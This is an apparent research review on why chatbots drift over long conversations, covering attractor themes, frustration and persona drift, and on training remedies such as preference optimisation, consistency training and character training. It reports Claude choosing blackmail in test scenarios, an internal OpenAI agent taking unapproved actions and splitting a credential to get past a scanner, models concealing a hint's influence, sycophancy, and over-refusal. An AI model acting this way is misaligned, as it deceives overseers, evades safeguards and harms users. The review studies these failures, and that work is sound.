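If spiritual bliss and unsafe replies had a common cause, models prone to one should be prone to the other. Anthropic's separate tests allow a rough comparison. Opus 4.1 reached spiritual bliss in 32% of its conversations with itself, and Opus 4.5 reached it in none. Opus 4.5 also handled simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm much better than Opus 4.1.

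The two weaknesses improved together, as they would if they had a common cause. But Anthropic changed many things between the two models, including how they respond to people at risk, and unrelated improvements would produce the same result. Opus 4.5 also corrected course less often than Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 in the sycophancy test, so the absence of bliss evidently didn't make it good at reversing its earlier agreement.

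Sonnet 4.5 may be an exception in the other direction. If *Worldviews in Large Language Models* is right, it readily reaches the bliss phases when talking to another model, but it recognised the escalating psychosis early in Sterna and colleagues' scripted conversation. This suggests that a model prone to mystical talk can still notice when a person is unwell.

Lu and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison, because the same three models drifted in both philosophical and therapy-like conversations. This supports a link between the two kinds of conversation, but the researchers measured the models' position on the Assistant Axis, not whether they reached a recurring theme. Their simulated philosophers also pressed the models about consciousness, whereas the copies of Opus 4 raised it themselves.

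A direct test would take a few dozen models, record how often each reaches a recurring theme in self-conversation, and then score the same models' replies to simulated users in crisis. It would have to compare models of similar age and ability, since newer models may do better on both measures for unrelated reasons. It should also count dull themes, such as GPT-5.2's procedures. If frequent convergence on any kind of theme predicted unsafe replies, the problem would probably be a general tendency to keep going in the same direction. If only mystical themes predicted them, the content of those themes would be a more likely cause.

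## Trials of training and steering that hold a model steady

Several trials have modified a single model and compared it with the original. Some made the model much steadier, but the trials mostly used puzzles, trick questions and dangerous requests. Almost none involved long conversations with people in distress.

### Training on the failure itself

The most direct remedy is to train on examples of the failure alongside better replies. OpenAI did this as part of its retraining of GPT-5 Instant in October 2025, but it published too little about the training to show what helped.

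The best-documented trial concerns a model's apparent distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer. Replies from Google's Gemma 3 27B began with apologies and ended with expressions of despair. On a frustration scale from 0 to 10, they averaged 1.5 at the first turn and 5.5 at the eighth. Models from other companies reached 5 in less than 1% of such conversations.

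The researchers paired 280 of Gemma's frustrated replies with calm replies it had written to the same questions under reassuring instructions. They deleted those instructions, then trained Gemma on the pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the calm reply in each pair more likely relative to the frustrated one. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of mathematics or emotional understanding. Training on calm replies alone didn't work.

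The training conversations apparently had no more than three turns, yet the improvement lasted for eight. Short examples can therefore prevent a decline that builds up over a longer conversation, at least when the same calm tone is right at every turn. Training on single exchanges did not prevent the decline in *SaFeR-Steer*, perhaps because judging a harmful request over several turns takes more than a steady tone.

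The trained Gemma was still poor at recovering. When Soligo and colleagues had it continue a reply that already expressed extreme distress, 38% of its continuations expressed high frustration. Recovery matters because a user may continue a troubled conversation of several hundred turns with an updated model. Recovery can improve, as it did between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5.

Training on examples of one failure can also be too narrow. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a different problem, in which Claude sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmail in fictional scenarios that offered an unethical way to reach a goal. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the example replies also gave ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell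 to about 3%. But training on scenarios that imitated the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. Likewise, a model trained only on transcripts of spiritual delusion might handle those well but miss a delusion about surveillance.

### Training a model to remember its instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a remedy that concerns memory more than character. OpenAI had built an internal model to work alone on a task for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model took actions that nobody had approved, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. It says that training for better recall of instructions produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (complete runs).

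OpenAI gives no figures for this and doesn't describe the training. Besides the training, it introduced new tests, monitoring of whole runs and more control for users before restoring access. Its published check replayed old incidents to evaluate the monitoring, so it doesn't show how much the training contributed.

Forgetting doesn't explain every incident either, so better memory for instructions wouldn't have prevented them all. In one, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into fragments, disguised them and reassembled them later, and it wrote openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

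For a chatbot, this kind of training would address the fading influence of early text that attention decay predicts. It might help a model follow its system prompt or take into account a remark about suicide made hours earlier. It would do less for a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which could still identify Lee's crisis but hadn't acted on it. OpenAI says the training is meant to prevent unwanted actions by agents, and it reports no test with people in distress.

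In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to reduce "persona drift" over many turns, but by "persona" they mean the user's profile. Their method, CORE, keeps evidence from the latest turn separate from the lasting profile and revises the profile only when a preference has really changed. A more accurate profile could help a chatbot give more suitable advice, but it wouldn't keep the chatbot in its own character.

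### Training for the same answer in different contexts

Consistency training uses pairs of inputs that differ only in something that shouldn't matter. One input might be a multiple-choice question, and the other the same question with "I think it's B" added. The model first answers the plain version. Training then makes that answer more likely for the version with the hint. If y is the model's original answer, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to y after reading x, training minimises

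loss = −log π(y | question with the hint)

The model supplies the correct behaviour itself, so nobody has to write new answers. Another version of the method matches the model's activations on the two inputs instead of its answers. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two versions. Matching answers protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules, while matching activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

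Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied consistency training to a problem closer to persona drift. A list of harmless biographical facts that together point to Hitler can lead a model to answer as Hitler. They trained Gemma 3 27B to give its ordinary answers to 200 such prompts about Hitler. The model then stopped adopting any of 44 personas, 43 of which were not in the training prompts. A version of the training that matched internal activations also prevented this, but it made the model behave worse in benign cases.

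They also trained Gemma to stay calm through 20 turns of rejection. The table shows how training against one problem affected the others. Lower is better in every column.

| Trained against | Following a misleading hint (original model = 1) | Success rate of harmful requests | Average frustration (0–10) | Extra compliance when a tester writes the reply's opening words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
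| Sycophancy (matching activations) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (matching answers) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (matching answers) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training for calm nearly eliminated frustration, but harmful requests succeeded 87% of the time, up from 49%. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging even when it should refuse. The same habit could be dangerous with someone in crisis, because a chatbot that stayed pleasant and engaged for 200 turns while the user asked about suicide methods would still look very stable.

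The other rows also show mixed results. Training against jailbreaks didn't reduce them at all on this test, though it made the model much less sycophantic and less frustrated. Training against sycophancy made frustration worse. These results show that a model that is steady in one respect may not be steady in another, though they all come from one model and others may differ.

Consistency training also assumes that added context should not change the answer, but in a crisis that context may be the most important part of the conversation. A model trained to give the same answer with and without an earlier hint of suicide would learn the failure that OpenAI tried to fix in May 2026. Training GPT-5.2 Instant to match its first-turn replies to Lee would have undone the improvement that came with more context.

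Training may also teach a model to hide an influence that still affects it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained two models to ignore misleading hints. After standard consistency training, the models mentioned the hint less often, even when it had changed their answer. One of the two, GPT-OSS-20B, also became more likely to follow the hint in the only multi-turn test. If this happened with recurring themes, a chatbot might stop writing "awakening" and "resonance" but still agree that the user had been chosen, and a count of forbidden words would wrongly suggest that the training had worked.

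Their alternative makes only one chosen behaviour consistent. Let p be the share of replies that choose the suggested answer when the hint is present, and q the share when it is absent. For each reply to the version with the hint, let T be 1 if it chooses that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

r = −(p − q) × (T − p)

If p is 40% and q is 5%, a reply that follows the hint gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that resists it gets −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. Nothing else in the reply affects the reward, so the model isn't penalized for mentioning the hint. On kinds of hint not used in training, this method worked at least as well as the standard one, and the models still usually mentioned the hint. It needed only 64 training questions, but 128 sampled replies to each version of each question.

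A developer could use the same idea to try to make a model endorse delusions as rarely at turn 100 as at turn 5, while letting the wording of its replies vary. Imran and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how well this would work in a long personal conversation.

Any form of consistency training depends on the model behaving well to begin with. Gautam and colleagues cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) as finding that it can reinforce misalignment a model already has. For example, a chatbot that flatters people in the first turn would learn to flatter them just as much in the hundredth turn.

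### Training a character from written traits

Character training tries to change what the model is like by default. Companies use it but publish few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version, which has three steps:

1. The researchers write about ten first-person statements describing the character.
2. A larger model plays the character and answers a set of prompts. The model in training answers the same prompts as itself, and preference optimisation teaches it to favour the larger model's answers.
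3. The newly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. It then trains on all of this text.

They trained three small models on 11 characters each and tested how well the models stayed in character. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual manner, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. A classifier then tried to recognise the new character from the second reply. Its score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 to 0.84 for models that had completed only the second step of training and 0.86 to 0.95 after the third. The training therefore helped a model return to its character after an earlier reply in a different one. But the test included only one earlier reply, and an ordinary one, while a chatbot deep in a delusional conversation may have to overcome hundreds of its own bad replies.

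The 11 characters included one that always agrees and excuses the user's mistakes, and another that deliberately gives harmful advice. The same procedure stabilised both good and bad characters. The well-meaning characters also differed in ways that could matter to a vulnerable user. The "loving" character validates feelings, while the "flourishing" character tells hard truths, and training for the "flourishing" character reduced sycophancy more than training for the "loving" one.

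Maiya and colleagues report notable losses of ability only for the harmful character. But in their results, Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the "flourishing" character and to 47.4 with the "loving" one. Both drops are well outside the margin of error. Gemma's scores rose slightly, so the loss isn't inevitable, but a developer who wants a chatbot to question false beliefs would have to check for it.

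Anthropic's experiments suggest that explaining a character's principles works better than only demonstrating good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude to advise users facing their own ethical dilemmas. This matched the best result from training that imitated the blackmail scenarios, while using about a twenty-eighth of the data, and it carried over better to other tests. The quality of the replies also mattered, as the rate of harmful actions was 19 times as high when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its written principles.

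After a model was trained on documents about Claude's principles and stories about AIs behaving admirably, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The tests placed an agent in tempting situations and did not involve a vulnerable user.

Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had another name, which supports the persona account. Kutasov and colleagues infer that Claude behaves worse when it is detached from its safety-trained character. But Claude still misbehaved at a high rate when the AI was called Claude, so keeping the character would have prevented only some of the failures.

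### Steering and reminders

Chen and colleagues (2025) use a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, to derive a persona vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait. According to Maiya and colleagues, developers can use this direction to monitor or steer the trait, including during fine-tuning. In preventative steering, a developer adds the direction for an unwanted trait during training, so that the training data pushes the model's parameters less towards that trait, and removes it afterwards. This guards against new training data changing the model's character, which could matter if a company trained on users' ratings, since these tend to favour agreeable replies. But a conversation doesn't change the parameters, so preventative steering doesn't directly prevent drift during a chat.

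Steering a model while it runs can make its replies less coherent. When Maiya and colleagues compared character-trained models with steered ones, a judge found the trained model more coherent in 78% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. But they steered towards strong traits such as sarcasm, which is a cruder intervention than the activation capping Lu and colleagues tried on three troubled conversations.

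Another approach changes only the context. *ContextEcho* inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens after a long coding session, just before the test question. This made the replies of all 23 models sound more like an assistant's. A developer could add such a reminder to an existing chatbot at almost no cost, but the test measured how replies sounded, and a reply that sounds like an assistant's can still be dangerous. Shimgekar and colleagues gave chatbots a running score of delusional language. This score is more relevant to safety, but it concerns the user, not the chatbot's character.

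### What developers say they trained against

Although Anthropic has published extensive tests of attractor themes, it didn't claim to have trained against them when it described their fading in the Claude Mythos Preview card. Elsewhere in the card, it says it trained the model towards the values in its written constitution.

Spiritual bliss may have faded as a side effect of broader training. Anthropic substantially changed its safety training after Claude 4, according to Kutasov and colleagues, and the company found no spiritual bliss from the 4.5 generation onwards. But the timing doesn't point to a particular method, because Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on the imitation scenarios and Opus 4.5 was not.

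Developers cite harm to users as a reason for some training, but not for training against attractor themes. OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, for example, covers self-harm, delusions and emotional reliance. Misbehaviour by agents motivated both *Teaching Claude Why* and OpenAI's training on memory. It is unclear whether any developer has trained a model specifically against attractor themes, let alone to protect users.

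### Whether the gains carry over

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* tested, without any training, whether a conversation full of recurring themes makes a model respond less safely. Two copies of a model exchanged 60 messages. The researchers then put that conversation in the model's context and added one of 300 harmful requests, mostly about hazardous science. In an empty chat, the five models with room to improve had responded safely to between 36% and 72% of the requests. After the dialogue, all five responded safely more often, with a large gain for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a very small one for GPT-4.1 nano.

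This comes close to a comparison the simulation studies never made, in which the same request follows a long harmless conversation. Here, models were safer with the longer context. The dialogues also began with a prompt that gave the models freedom to explore, so length wasn't the only difference, but a long context evidently doesn't have to weaken refusals.

The gain was larger after dialogues that ended in spiritual bliss. Those dialogues came mainly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while the others came mainly from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3, so the difference may be due to the models. A dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer, which suggests the spiritual content wasn't essential. Grok became less discriminating and refused about six times as many harmless requests as before.

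A system prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care also made models considerably safer, and they refused few additional harmless requests. On this evidence, training a model to avoid spiritual themes would probably not strengthen its refusals. The paper proposes testing the opposite approach, which is to train the state that follows a dialogue into the model to preserve the benefit.

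But refusing to explain a dangerous synthesis is very different from questioning a delusion. After the dialogues, the models were more likely to agree that truth is relative and that nature is conscious. A chatbot with those leanings might refuse every request about weapons and still agree with Lee that reality is a simulation. The study didn't test this, so training against the theme could still help in delusional conversations.

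There is even less evidence on whether safety training for long conversations changes how copies of a model talk to each other. Character training can change what they discuss. Two copies of Maiya and colleagues' sarcastic model produced an extremely detailed analysis of watching paint dry, while copies trained to care about human flourishing discussed how they might contribute to society. But the researchers used these conversations as training material and didn't measure whether they settled into recurring themes.

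A fairly small experiment could test both directions with four copies of one open-weight model. One copy would train on examples that steer away from recurring themes, another on long conversations with simulated users in crisis, a third on both, and the last on neither. Each would then talk to itself and answer the same crisis messages early and late in a conversation. If the first copy lost its themes but its late replies were no safer, training against themes would have fixed a different weakness from the one behind the safety loss.

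Clinicians should also rate the warmth of the replies, because a model trained to be steady may become colder towards people in distress. None of these trials was designed to detect that. The test of emotional understanding that Gemma passed after its training measures what a model knows about feelings, which doesn't guarantee how it will treat someone who is frightened. Anthropic's testers sometimes saw excessive pushback from Haiku 4.5, which is a reason to check for coldness.
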